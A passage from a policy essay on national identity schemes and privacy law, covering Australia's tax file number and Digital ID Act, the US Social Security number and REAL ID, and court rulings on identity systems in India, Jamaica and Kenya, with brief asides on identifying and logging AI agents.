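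Parliament made the larger extensions deliberately, and politics explains them. The Australian Privacy Foundation argues in its *APF TFN Submission* (1999) that the government started with benefit claimants and students because they had little political voice, while most other people didn't think they were affected. By 1999, according to the ANAO, quoting a tax file number was in effect mandatory for more than five million people. The Foundation complained that the ANAO then argued that it was only fair to compel everyone, since these groups were already compelled.

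The ANAO confirmed that the number helped to collect tax. The case for matching benefits data was weaker, at least at first. Clarke calculated in *Matches Played Under Rafferty's Rules* that the programme had lost money in its first three years and was then only breaking even.

Clarke concluded in 1991 that the government's assurances had been "worthless". That is fair for the promise about tax, which lasted less than two years, but some of the protections held. Two decades after the law passed, the Law Reform Commission reported that no one was legally obliged to disclose a number and that the guidelines still prohibited its use as a general identifier. But pressure to go further had continued, and in August 2000 the Australian House of Representatives' *Review of the ANAO Report No.37 1998-99* recommended investigating a return to matching tax records with health insurance data.

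A later government proposed an "Access Card" for health and welfare services. Clarke (2007) objected, as he had twenty years earlier, that the plan involved much more than a card. In 2007 the government withdrew its bill and the project ended.

### The Digital ID Act 2024

Australia's *Digital ID Act 2024* became law on 30 May 2024. Here, a digital ID is a reusable online proof of identity that a person sets up with a provider and then uses to sign in to services. A summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, *Australia to implement landmark national Digital ID system*, quotes the assurance given to Parliament that digital ID "is not a card, it's not a unique number". The Act's details show that its drafters had the old objections in mind.

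The Act lets public bodies and companies apply to become accredited providers, and does not put everyone into a central register. The competition regulator decides who qualifies, and the Information Commissioner enforces the privacy rules. A company that passes identity information between a provider and a service cannot keep the user's name, address or date of birth once the session ends (section 56). But accreditation is optional, and the privacy rules bind providers only when they are delivering accredited services. A company whose AI agent signed in to a service for a user could still log the whole task, unless the company was itself accredited and the log formed part of its accredited services.

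Section 47 limits linkability by barring a provider that assigns a person an identifier and gives it to one service from giving the same identifier to another. This stops two services from identifying shared customers by comparing identifiers, which agencies could do with tax file numbers. The exceptions include one for investigating any criminal offence. The Act also bars providers from using biometrics, such as a facial scan, to find out whether someone has more than one digital ID. Clarke had complained in 1987 that the Australia Card assumed one identity per person, although using an alias had never in itself been a crime.

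Section 53 limits profiling by prohibiting providers from using or disclosing information about which services a person has accessed, or when and how. The prohibition applies even if the person consents, since people often agree to such terms without reading them. Providers can still use the information to improve their own systems, to comply with the Act, or where another law requires or authorises it.

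Police can obtain biometric information only with a warrant or the person's consent. They can get other personal information in a few more situations, for example if the provider is satisfied that the police have already started proceedings against someone (section 54). Each agency must report every year how many requests it made and how many succeeded. These restrictions apply despite any other law, including later ones, so a line in an unrelated Act should not be enough to loosen them, as it was with the tax file number. A future parliament could still loosen them, but it would have to do so explicitly. The ban on profiling lacks this protection, because any other law can authorise an exception.

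Section 74 makes the digital ID voluntary. A participating service must offer a reasonably accessible alternative without substantially worse terms. In the Act's example, a bank may require a digital ID for online applications as long as customers can open the same account at their nearest branch. This requirement is a more practical safeguard against de facto compulsion than simply stating that nobody has to enrol.

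However, the regulator can exempt small businesses and services that operate solely online, among others. An online-only bank could therefore apply to make digital ID a condition of opening an account. Federal agencies cannot get exemptions, but state agencies can. *Senators Canavan and Rennick's Additional Comments* criticised the difference and reported that, at a committee hearing in February 2024, witnesses from the National Australia Bank and the Australian Banking Association would not rule out seeking an exemption. The regulator must consider whether an exemption would unduly undermine access to services of that kind. This might stop a whole industry from requiring digital ID, but the law does not prohibit that outcome.

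Uptake in 2025 and 2026 is a poor test of whether this safeguard works. The Act first admitted federal bodies and let the minister decide whether to admit others early. It opened applications to all eligible businesses two years after it commenced, no later than the start of December 2026. People who signed up before then were mostly choosing how to deal with the government. Banks and other companies are only now gaining a general right to join, and the regulator's decisions on their requests for exemptions will determine how easily their customers can refuse to use a digital ID.

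## The United States: the Social Security number and REAL ID

The United States introduced the Social Security number in 1936 with no rule about who else could ask for it, whereas Australia's tax file number began with legal limits that Parliament later loosened. Congress tried to limit requests for the Social Security number in 1974, but too many agencies already depended on it. Americans have never had a national identity card, but nearly all have a Social Security number. Since 2005, federal law has also set standards, known as REAL ID, for driving licences. Many states refused to apply them, and airports began enforcing them only in May 2025.

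### A number for recording wages

The Social Security Act of 1935 promised pensions based on workers' earnings, so the government had to keep separate wage records for tens of millions of people. Officials chose to identify workers by number because names were too ambiguous, according to *The Story of the Social Security Number* (Puckett 2009), a history from the agency that issues the numbers. The Fred Smiths of New York City had so much trouble with creditors and courts that they formed an association to tell themselves apart. Some agencies used fingerprints, but the public associated those with crime. About 35 million people had Social Security numbers by mid-1937. Officials at first took applicants' word for who they were, and did not require proof of identity from every applicant until 1978.

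Workers wanted to know what would happen to the details on the application form. The Social Security Board promised that only government employees who needed this information for Social Security work would see it, and in June 1937 it made this promise its first regulation. But the promise covered only the Board's own files, so others could still use the number. State unemployment agencies adopted it almost at once, and some employers preferred to hire people who already had one. Other employers handed out their own questionnaires with the official form, asking about religion and union membership, and the Board publicly warned them to stop.

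In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they set up a new system of account numbers for individuals, because one system would be cheaper than several. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number*, agencies did little about the order for almost two decades because they had no real incentive to change their records. Once computers gave them a reason to change, the Civil Service Commission adopted the number for federal employees in 1961, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for taxpayers in 1962, and the armed forces for their members by the end of the decade.

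Congress then added uses of its own. Banks had to collect customers' numbers from 1970, and applicants for federal benefits had to have one from 1975. In 1981 Congress required the numbers of all adults in a household before a child could get a subsidised school lunch. It extended the requirement to student borrowers in 1986, and in 1996 a welfare law extended it to marriage licences and divorce decrees, to help find parents who owed child support. Most of these uses had a sensible purpose, such as preventing fraud, and none looked by itself like a decision to number the population.

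From 1946 to 1972 the Social Security card carried the words "Not For Identification". The Social Security Administration's *Version History* shows that the 1961 revision changed the legend to "For Social Security and Tax Purposes -- Not For Identification", a year before the IRS adopted the number. Officials thus updated the legend to fit a new use. The words were accurate about the card, which had no photograph and could not show that the person holding it was its owner, but they did not limit how the number could be used.

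An early case showed that a Social Security number was weak proof of identity. In 1938 a wallet maker put a sample Social Security card in its wallets, printed with the real number of an executive's secretary. Many buyers used the number as their own, and 5,755 people were using it in 1943.

### Why the 1974 limits did not hold

By 1971 a task force at the Social Security Administration had concluded that adults were beginning to need a number "to function effectively", even if they never worked in a job that Social Security covered. Congress responded with Section 7 of the Privacy Act of 1974, which barred federal, state and local agencies from denying people a right or benefit for refusing to disclose their number. Agencies that asked for the number also had to say whether disclosure was mandatory and how they would use it.

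The section had two exemptions. Agencies could insist on the number if a federal statute required it, or if earlier rules already required it for a system running by January 1975. The second exemption protected many existing uses, and the first let Congress add more by ordinary legislation. Congress did so in the Tax Reform Act of 1976, which allowed states to demand the number for taxes, public assistance, driving licences and vehicle registration, even if they had not required it before. An official commission that studied the two laws found that they had "essentially preserved the status quo".

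Section 7 also left out private companies. A shop or an insurer could refuse to serve a customer who withheld her number. In Government Executive's *When Numbers Lie* (2004), an official, Streckewald, recalled that organisations "just kind of grabbed onto it, and there were no rules against it". Many people also liked having only one number to remember.

The courts seldom helped people who objected to disclosing their Social Security numbers. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement that welfare applicants disclose theirs, and another court found no constitutional violation when an employer fired a woman for withholding hers. The Congressional Research Service explains that judges asked whether people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the number, and found it hard to conclude that they did when so many records already contained it. Wider use of the number therefore weakened the legal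 case against using it in more places. In Australia, companies could not freely ask for people's tax file numbers, and the number did not become a general password for private business.

### Equifax and the number as a password

An identifier distinguishes one person from another, and works even if everyone knows it. An authenticator proves that a person is who she claims to be. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Uses of Social Security Numbers in the Private Sector* notes that an authenticator is supposed to be secret or unique to the individual. American companies used the Social Security number as both. They filed a customer's records under it, then asked her to recite it, or its last four digits, to prove who she was.

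In *The Future of the Social Security Number*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, former homeland security official Rosenzweig (2018) compares the use of one number by many organisations to reusing a password. A reused password is only as safe as the least secure place that stores it, and each new organisation that asked for the number became another place that stored it.

Equifax, which compiles credit reports, was one of them. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how attackers got into the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. Starting on 13 May 2017, they ran about 9,000 database queries over roughly 76 days. They found unencrypted passwords that opened dozens of unrelated databases. Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic, but a digital certificate had expired about ten months earlier, so encrypted traffic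 went uninspected. According to Kanell (2018), the company counted 146.6 million names, 146.6 million dates of birth and 145.5 million Social Security numbers stolen.

Where a lender treated the number as proof of identity, a thief with a name and number could borrow in a stranger's name. If lenders had used the number only to find the right file, the thief would still have had to prove that he was that person. A bank can cancel a stolen card in minutes, but the Social Security Administration gives victims new numbers only in rare cases, and Puckett warns that a new number can cause trouble with agencies and employers because the old records stay under the old one. Equifax sold identity checks to the IRS, the Postal Service and the Social Security Administration. It later agreed to pay at least $575 million, or about $4 for each person affected, in a settlement with the FTC, the consumer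 protection regulator, and other authorities.

Rosenzweig suggested that the government publish everyone's Social Security number, as phone books once published telephone numbers, so that no company could keep treating it as a secret. This would probably end that practice, and the loss of secrecy might be smaller than it sounds, since he reported that criminals could buy an adult's number for as little as $1. But it would not reduce linkability, because anyone with two files could still join them by number, and more people would be able to do so. The FTC proposed a less drastic remedy, national standards for how businesses verify customers' identities.

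Removing the number from existing systems is expensive. In 2006 officials estimated that taking it off the cards for Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, would cost over $300 million. By 2012 their estimate had risen to as much as $845 million. An identifier for an AI agent could avoid the password problem if it used a pair of cryptographic keys, with a public key to name the agent and a secret key to prove that a message came from it. The owner could replace both keys after a theft, but the agent's actions would be no harder to link.

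### REAL ID and the states

Before REAL ID, Congress had tried once to standardise driving licences. Laws passed in 1996 and 1997 would have put Social Security numbers on them, but Congress repealed that requirement in 1999. The attacks of September 11, 2001, in which several hijackers had used state-issued identity documents, revived interest in standardising licences. In 2005 the House of Representatives attached the REAL ID Act to an emergency spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and for tsunami relief. The Senate passed the package 100–0 without holding hearings on REAL ID.

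To comply with the REAL ID Act, a state had to check, among other things, an applicant's proof of identity, lawful status and Social Security number before issuing a licence, and give other states electronic access to its driver database. States could decline, but after three years federal agencies would stop accepting their licences for purposes such as boarding a commercial flight or entering certain federal buildings.

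Maine's legislature voted in January 2007 to refuse to implement the REAL ID Act. Montana and New Hampshire passed laws against taking part that year, and within about two years roughly two dozen states had adopted laws or resolutions opposing the Act. They objected partly because of the cost, which associations of governors, state legislatures and licensing agencies had estimated at more than $11 billion over five years, most of which the states would have to pay themselves.

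The campaign against REAL ID brought together groups that agreed on little else. The American Civil Liberties Union warned of a national identity card and a national database. The libertarian Cato Institute objected to federal control, and Gun Owners of America feared that the government would use the system to track gun buyers. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative Christian organisation, also opposed it, and some Christians associated compulsory numbering with the mark of the beast in the Book of Revelation. This range of opponents made it possible to defeat REAL ID in both Republican and Democratic legislatures, much as cross-party support had helped NO2ID in Britain.

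The states also had practical leverage. The Department of Homeland Security would turn away millions of voters at airports if it carried out its threat, and they might well blame Washington. In 2008 the department gave every state more time, even treating a letter from Montana, which had made clear that it would not comply, as a request for an extension. The deadline moved from May 2008 to the end of 2009, then to 2011 and 2013. The department later set a deadline of October 2020, postponed it by a year because of the pandemic, and then moved it to May 2023 and finally to 7 May 2025. Jaffin (2026) observes in *REAL ID enforcement is here* that the repeated delays had made the warnings easy to ignore.

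Yet the states had stopped resisting well before then. In January 2016 the department announced that from 2018 it would refuse licences at airports from states that had neither complied nor obtained an extension, and this time residents who needed to fly put pressure on their legislatures. In 2017 Maine and Montana changed their laws to let residents choose between a REAL ID and an ordinary licence. By September 2020 the department had judged all fifty states compliant.

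### Flying without a REAL ID

A traveller without a REAL ID can show a passport, a military ID or another approved document. If she has none of these, she can ask the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, to check her identity. The check was free for the first months after May 2025. On 20 November 2025 the agency proposed an $18 fee, and on 1 December, according to AAAE's *TSA to Charge $45 to Travelers without a REAL ID* (2025), it announced a $45 fee instead, starting on 1 February 2026. Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026) confirms that the fee still applied in November 2026.

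According to the official TSA payment form, each adult must pay separately, and each payment lasts ten days. Someone who took a short trip every month would pay $540 a year. Miami International Airport warns of extra screening and a process that can take up to 30 minutes. Paying also does not guarantee a flight. The Port of Seattle, which runs the city's airport, tells passengers that the TSA may fail to confirm who they are, and that those who decline the check may not get through security.

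Afar's *Still Don't Have a Real ID?* reports that the new process includes scanning a traveller's photograph and matching it to government databases. Someone who refused a REAL ID because she distrusted those databases may therefore have to accept a face scan at the airport. The article also reports that, according to the TSA, roughly 94% of travellers had acceptable identification. That figure excludes people who have stopped flying and does not measure consent.

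REAL ID probably survived because opponents had no single scheme to cancel. Blair's identity cards depended on one national register, which one Act of Parliament could destroy. Under REAL ID, states issue the cards through licensing offices they would run anyway, and people could get one when they renewed an ordinary licence. The delays made the federal government look weak, but they also helped REAL ID survive, because few people faced a penalty until most already had a suitable document. Biometric Update's *TSA’s new identity verification fee signals major shift in post–REAL ID enforcement* describes the paid check as a "safety valve", and it does let the agency avoid stranding everyone who arrives without the right card.

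Critics can reply that this is compulsion in practice. TSA's *Alternative Identity Verification Fee Development Report* (2025) refers to people who "voluntarily" use the paid check, but a person with no other acceptable document has to use it or miss her flight. That is a serious loss for someone with a job or family in a distant city. The government also imposed the cost to make people comply.

The objection is right about identification in general, since nobody can count on flying without proving their identity to the government. It is weaker against REAL ID itself, because a passport works just as well and a person can drive with an ordinary licence. In Britain, a passport would not have been an alternative, because getting one would have meant joining the register. The $45 fee still falls hardest on poorer people who fly too rarely to have arranged the right papers. A scheme for AI agents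 could use the same method by letting unregistered agents reach a service only after a slower and more expensive check. The scheme would be meaningfully voluntary only if that check remained affordable and collected no more information than registration would.

### Linking records that already exist

The states had resisted REAL ID as a new system, but from 2025 the main dispute was over records that agencies already held, many of them filed under the Social Security number. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and give designated federal officials access to their unclassified records. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud. Supporters could point out that separate databases make it hard to notice when, for instance, one agency pays someone whom another has recorded as dead. The administration soon also sought data for immigration enforcement and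 voter checks, and opponents sued.

| Records | Use in dispute | Court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security files | Searches for fraud by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team | A judge in Maryland restricted access in March and April 2025; the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in June |
| Tax records | Finding the addresses of people whom immigration officers wanted to deport | One judge declined to stop the arrangement in May 2025; another blocked the IRS from sharing addresses in November |
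| Medicaid health insurance records | Immigration enforcement | A judge in California blocked this use for the states that had sued in August 2025, then allowed the sharing of basic details, such as addresses, in December |
| SAVE, a system for checking immigration status | Searches by Social Security number to check voters' citizenship | A judge in Washington declined to suspend the changes in November 2025 |

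The Privacy Act allows an agency to share records with its own employees who need them for their duties. In the Social Security case, the government argued that DOGE staff qualified, but Judge Ellen Hollander found that it had probably broken the Act because it had not shown why they needed records that identified individuals. The Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting, issued a short order that let the staff see the records while the case continued.

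Later disclosures strengthened the case for caution. In August 2025 the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied the master file of Social Security numbers to a cloud server without proper oversight. The agency replied that it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the court, saying that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

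Tax records had stronger protection on paper, because a specific law makes them confidential, with listed exceptions that include one for certain criminal investigations. The two judges disagreed about whether that exception covered the arrangement with immigration officers. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who blocked the sharing, objected partly to its scale. The immigration agency had asked about more than a million people, and the IRS had supplied addresses for about 47,000. A limit written for individual investigations is hard to apply when a computer can process a million requests at once, and any American law that opened a register of AI agents to investigators would have the same problem.

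Opponents of data linking could not boycott enrolment or refuse a card, as campaigners against identity cards had, because linking required neither. Workers who had given the IRS their addresses to pay their taxes often could not know that another agency had asked for them. The Medicaid case came closest to the revolt against REAL ID, because the states had collected the data and sued together to control its use. They kept some of the protection they had sought, but it did not cover addresses.

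## India, Jamaica and Kenya: identity schemes tested in court

American judges did little to slow the spread of the Social Security number, partly because so many organisations already held it. Courts in India, Jamaica and Kenya used constitutional rights to privacy to make governments justify their identity schemes. In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld most of Aadhaar, a biometric system covering nearly the whole population. Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down an entire identity law in 2019, and Kenya's High Court stopped a new card in 2021 because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data.

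### How an Aadhaar check works

India set up the Unique Identification Authority of India in 2009 to give every resident a number. Larkin and DiResta (2025), in *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust*, report that a third of the country had no birth certificate at the time. By July 2024 the Authority had generated more than 1.38 billion numbers. People enrol by giving their name, date of birth, gender and address, along with a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans.

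Suppose a woman goes to collect subsidised grain. She gives her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a scanner, which encrypts and signs the reading so that nobody can substitute a stored copy. The agency responsible for the grain sends the reading through an intermediary to the Authority's central database. The database returns only "yes" or "no", and the agency is not allowed to keep her fingerprint.

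Each check leaves a record with both the Authority and the agency. According to the majority in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the Authority receives codes for the agency, the intermediary and the device. It does not receive the device's location or internet address, and the law forbids it to collect the purpose of the check. The majority therefore considered the system "purpose blind". But an agency's code can reveal the purpose. If the code belongs to a food department, the person was probably collecting food, and a hospital's code would reveal something more private.

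Before the judgment, the Authority kept these records for six months and archived them for another five years. Agencies and intermediaries kept theirs for two years and archived them for five more. The records could therefore show which organisations had checked a person's identity over most of a decade, much like the log of checks in Britain's National Identity Register.

### The 2018 judgment

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012, but Parliament did not pass a law authorising it until 2016. In 2017, nine Supreme Court judges ruled unanimously in his case that privacy is a fundamental right. The digital rights group EFF called the ruling "a resounding victory for privacy". The state could still restrict the right through a law that had a legitimate aim and was proportionate to it.

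Five judges then applied this test to Aadhaar. The majority divided proportionality into four requirements:

1. The measure must have a legitimate goal. The government wanted welfare to reach the people entitled to it, and welfare schemes cost about 3% of GDP.
2. It must be a suitable means of reaching that goal. The majority accepted that welfare schemes had suffered because officials could not reliably establish who people were.
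3. There must be no less restrictive alternative that would work equally well. The majority found none.
4. It must not burden people's rights disproportionately. The majority considered the data minimal and weighed the loss of privacy against poor people's rights to food, shelter and employment.

The third requirement is easier for a government to meet than it looks. A less intrusive system will usually be a little less effective at something, so the government can argue that such a system is not an equal alternative. The result depends on how much evidence the judges demand. In India, the government produced a great deal of evidence, which satisfied the majority of the judges.

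Four of the five judges upheld the core of the scheme, with Justice Ashok Bhushan writing separately. But the majority removed or narrowed several parts of it.

| Part of the scheme | The majority's decision |
|---|---|
| Requiring Aadhaar for welfare | Upheld for benefits paid from central government funds, but not for earned benefits such as a government employee's pension |
| Linking Aadhaar to tax numbers | Upheld, to remove duplicate and fake tax numbers |
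| Private companies checking identity under a contract | Struck down |
| Linking Aadhaar to mobile phone numbers | Struck down, because a government department had ordered it without a law |
| Requiring Aadhaar for school admission | Not allowed |
| Archiving records of checks for five years | Struck down; six months was "more than sufficient" unless a court or a pending dispute needed the records |
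| Keeping metadata about checks | Struck down in its existing form |
| Disclosing a person's data under a court order | Upheld, if the person gets a chance to object |
| Disclosing data for national security | Allowed in principle, but on the decision of a more senior official, preferably together with a judicial officer |

Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act let any company or person use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity "for any purpose" under a contract. This private use failed the first step of the privacy test, which requires a basis in law, because a contract is not a law. The majority also feared that companies would exploit people's biometric and personal details commercially.

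The majority admitted that enrolment "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who needs welfare. It upheld the requirement anyway, reasoning that an identity would help poor people claim what the state owed them. The judges thought the scheme most helped the people who had the least choice about enrolling, whereas the usual worry is that de facto compulsion harms them. The court's argument is stronger for people who had no papers before than for those who already had a working ration card.

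On surveillance, The Hindu's *Aadhaar gets thumbs up from Supreme Court* quotes Justice A. K. Sikri's view that Aadhaar's structure "makes it very difficult to create the profile of a person". He reasoned that each record contained limited information and that merging information held by different bodies was banned.

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud disagreed and would have struck down the whole programme. He accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate aim, but did not think the government had shown that less intrusive methods would fail. He argued that once every organisation files people under the same number, that number links their databases, and anyone with access can reconstruct a person's life. He also thought that records of identity checks could reveal where people had been. The majority disagreed with him on the facts as well as the law, saying that the Authority did not receive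 internet addresses.

Chandrachud also objected that the Authority both ran Aadhaar and handled complaints about it, and that people whose rights it violated could not start a prosecution themselves. The majority agreed that the law should let individuals start prosecutions. His other objection was that the government had passed the Act as a Money Bill, which the upper house of Parliament cannot block. If his view had prevailed, the government would have had to stop using the data, and to destroy it if no new law was passed within a year.

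### Denied benefits, leaks and satisfied users

The challengers argued that failed fingerprint checks cut people off from benefits. The Authority put its biometric accuracy at 99.76%, and the majority reasoned that shelving Aadhaar would make 99.76% of beneficiaries suffer to protect the rest. This doesn't follow, because the figure measures how well the technology recognises people, not how many would go hungry without it. Even at that rate, the system would fail to recognise 2.4 million people in every billion.

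The Supreme Court of India's judgment also cites less favourable figures from a 2012 study in rural areas, which found that fingerprints could authenticate 98.13% of residents. Accuracy was 96.5% with a person's best finger and 99.3% with two fingers. Manual work and age wear down fingerprints, so failures are likely to be more common among labourers and old people, who often need help most. To address this, the judges required officials to accept other proof of identity when a check failed, but that protects people only if officials follow the rule.

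Later evidence supports the critics in part. The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) ran a randomised trial of fingerprint checks for subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce food losses, and they cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number. When officials began using data from the checks to decide how much grain to send to each shop, losses fell substantially, but people entitled to the food also received less.

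Aadhaar data has also leaked repeatedly. In January 2018 a reporter for *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees for a login that returned the name, address and other details for any Aadhaar number she entered. Larkin and DiResta describe an October 2023 leak that put details of about 815 million Indians, including Aadhaar and passport numbers, on the dark web. Press reports linked that leak to Covid-19 test records, not to the central biometric database. If so, the numbers leaked from one of the many other places that stored them, as Social Security numbers did from Equifax.

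Most users nevertheless seem content. Larkin and DiResta cite a 2019 survey in which 95% of adults used Aadhaar at least once a month and 90% of those users were somewhat or very satisfied. This is better evidence of public legitimacy than enrolment figures, but users were judging a service that gave them food or let them open a bank account, and their satisfaction does not show what they thought of the records. A survey of users could also easily miss people who had lost access to benefits.

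### Private companies return

The 2018 judgment left Parliament free to allow private use by law. Within a year, Parliament passed the 2019 amendments, which let banks and phone companies verify customers through Aadhaar if the customers agreed and had other ways to identify themselves. In January 2025 the government changed its rules so that other private organisations could apply for permission to check people's identities, for purposes that include making everyday life easier. According to Larkin and DiResta, the government began giving private companies access to Aadhaar's face recognition the following month.

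The new arrangement is narrower than section 57, because organisations need government approval and cannot rely on a contract alone. But "ease of living" could describe almost any convenient service. The majority had objected to private use partly because companies could exploit people's data, and a rule permitting that use does not remove the risk. The court said that any new law on private use would also face scrutiny, so its 2018 ruling limited how the government could authorise private use more than it limited private use itself.

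### Jamaica: a whole Act struck down

Jamaica's Parliament passed the National Identification and Registration Act on 21 November 2017 while the opposition was absent. The Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019) records that the bill passed with 268 amendments. Julian Robinson, general secretary of the opposition People's National Party, challenged parts of the Act in court before it came into force. His party supported a national identity system in principle and had started work on one while in power.

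The Act required every citizen and resident to enrol and made it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse. The register would hold photographs, fingerprints, signatures and eye colour, and could also hold iris scans, vein patterns and blood types. Public bodies would have to demand the number or card before providing goods or services, and private businesses could demand it too.

In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), three judges of the Supreme Court of Jamaica unanimously declared the whole Act void. They held that the government had to show that each restriction was "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society", the standard in Jamaica's charter of rights. The government offered one affidavit with a policy paper attached. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes found that this evidence did not explain why a voluntary scheme would not work. As far as he could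 tell, compulsion would only enrol more people faster, and he did not accept that as sufficient justification. Justice David Batts added that if the Act aimed to prevent fraud, it assumed that all Jamaicans were involved in fraud.

Sykes said that even a voluntary scheme would have failed because of how the Act handled data. Section 39 appeared to give outside organisations access to the database itself, when a yes or no answer would have been enough. The Act set no time limit on keeping records of checks and did not require outside organisations to delete the data they obtained. The maximum fine for misusing that data was 500,000 Jamaican dollars, which Sykes thought a company might accept as a cost of doing business. The Act's stated purposes also included statistics on people's "social, economic and general activities". He could not see where such statistics would come from unless officials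 tracked what people did with their cards.

Both sides had cited the Aadhaar judgment, and Sykes listed more than a dozen differences between the two schemes. Aadhaar did not record why an identity check was made, kept information in separate places and did not punish people for not enrolling. He went too far in calling Aadhaar simply voluntary, since the Indian majority had acknowledged that people on welfare had little choice. But one important difference was that India's government had given its court detailed evidence about welfare fraud and how the system worked, and Jamaica's had not.

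The Jamaican judges also drew on Chandrachud's dissent when they struck down their country's identity law, seven months after the Delhi ruling. Sykes preferred his view that an independent body should supervise whoever holds the data, and Batts adopted his warning about reducing a person's many identities to a single number.

Robinson had challenged only some sections, but the judges decided that the rest could not stand alone. Batts reasoned that the scheme depended on covering everybody, so a version without compulsion would be a different law from the one Parliament had passed. The court would allow the government a database, a number and a card, but it would not redesign the scheme.

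### Jamaica's second attempt

Jamaica's prime minister, Andrew Holness, promised a new bill and a data protection law. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Government Tables New NIDS and Registration Act* (2020) describes voluntary enrolment as a "major feature" of the new bill. A parliamentary committee met 31 times to consider it. OpenGlobalRights' *Reforming digital identification in Jamaica’s low-trust environment* reports that the committee received more than 102 written submissions and that the public comments led to several important changes, including a requirement that the new identification authority comply with the Data Protection Act from the start.

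| | 2017 Act | 2021 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Compulsory, with a criminal penalty | Voluntary, and people can cancel it |
| Biometric data | Photograph, fingerprints, eye colour and signature; optionally iris scans, vein patterns, blood type and more | Photograph, fingerprints and, for adults, a signature |
| Uses of the database | Identification and statistics | Enrolling people, storing their details, issuing numbers and cards, and checking them |
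| Supervision | No provision for auditing the authority | An inspectorate whose directions the authority must follow, and an appeal tribunal |

*The National Identification and Registration Act, 2021* (Parliament of Jamaica, 2021) changed the rules on compulsory enrolment more than the amount of data the authority can collect. The authority can still ask for a person's addresses, occupation, parents' names and spouse's name, and for up to seven reference numbers, including those for tax, passports, driving licences and voting. Sykes had worried that collecting these numbers in one place would make it easy to connect government files. If someone cancels her enrolment, the authority may keep some of her data for legal reasons, and she gets the same number if she enrols again.

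These remaining features explain some of the continued criticism. Biometric Update's *Data privacy concerns persist over national digital identity system for Jamaica* reports that the country's Public Defender called the amount of data in the draft "massive". The NIDS Coalition's *Submission to the Joint Select Committee of Parliament* (2021) came from 13 organisations, including disability, HIV and anti-corruption groups, and began its argument with "System design is everything".

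Jamaica Gleaner's *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist* (2026) reports that by July 2026 all ten members of the bankers' association accepted the card, alongside passports, driving licences and voter cards. A customer can open a low-risk account with any one of these IDs and a taxpayer number. Some banks have begun connecting to a platform that exchanges identity data with the customer's consent. As long as banks accept the alternatives, people can refuse the card without serious hardship.

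The government tested its promise of voluntary registration in November 2026, when Holness wanted people to register before they could get disaster relief, to prevent fraud and duplicate payments. RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief* reports that National Integrity Action, an anti-corruption group that had joined the coalition, objected that strict identity checks after a disaster were counterproductive. Fraud by claimants is a real risk when an agency hands out supplies quickly. But the Auditor General had found problems with accountability, stock control and procurement at the disaster agency in its relief for victims of Hurricane Melissa, and registering the victims would not fix those. Registration would also not be voluntary in practice for a family that had lost its home and needed relief.

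### Kenya: stopped by a missing assessment

Kenya's government created its scheme in late 2018 through an amendment in a law that changed many unrelated statutes. The amendment set up a central population database and allowed officials to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. Everyone who enrolled would get a single number, the Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". In 2019 officials registered more than 35 million people in a few months.

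The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies challenged the scheme in court. Nubians, a minority whose ancestors came from Sudan, had long faced extra vetting when they applied for identity cards, and feared that a new identity number based on existing papers would shut them out of more services. While the case continued, the High Court let registration go on but barred the government from making it compulsory, collecting DNA or denying services to unregistered people.

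On 30 January 2020, three Kenyan judges ruled that collecting DNA and home coordinates was intrusive and unnecessary, and therefore unconstitutional. They allowed the government to proceed with the database once it had put a comprehensive set of rules in place, and recognised that some people might be excluded without such rules. Kenya had passed a Data Protection Act in November 2019, after mass registration had ended, but had not yet fully implemented it.

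The government issued regulations in October 2020 and began producing cards the next month. The Katiba Institute, which campaigns for constitutional rights, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai challenged the rollout under section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how to reduce them. The government had not done one, and argued that the Act did not exist when officials collected the data.

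Justice Jairus Ngaah rejected that defence on 14 October 2021. He reasoned that the constitution had protected privacy since 2010 and the Act only gave effect to that existing right, so the Act covered data the government had collected earlier. He quashed the rollout and ordered an assessment. He did not rule on whether the card was a good idea, and he might have allowed the rollout if the government had done the assessment first. The remedy also came late, since tens of millions of people had given their fingerprints more than two years before.

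After William Ruto became president in 2022, his government dropped the Huduma name and introduced the Maisha Namba, a number that would stay with a person from birth to death, along with a new card and a digital version. The Katiba Institute again complained that the government had not done a proper impact assessment. The High Court suspended the rollout in December 2023 and again in July 2024, but lifted each order within weeks or months, and officials resumed issuing cards. Kenya's courts removed the most intrusive data and delayed the programme, but a similar one went ahead under a new name.

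### A mandatory agent log under the same questions

Proportionality can lead to different answers, as it did in India and Jamaica, and even the designers of China's identity layer for AI agents appeal to it. But judges in India, Jamaica and Kenya asked governments for similar things. Suppose a government wanted every provider to log everything its AI agents did, file the logs under each principal's verified name, keep them for five years and give a regulator access.

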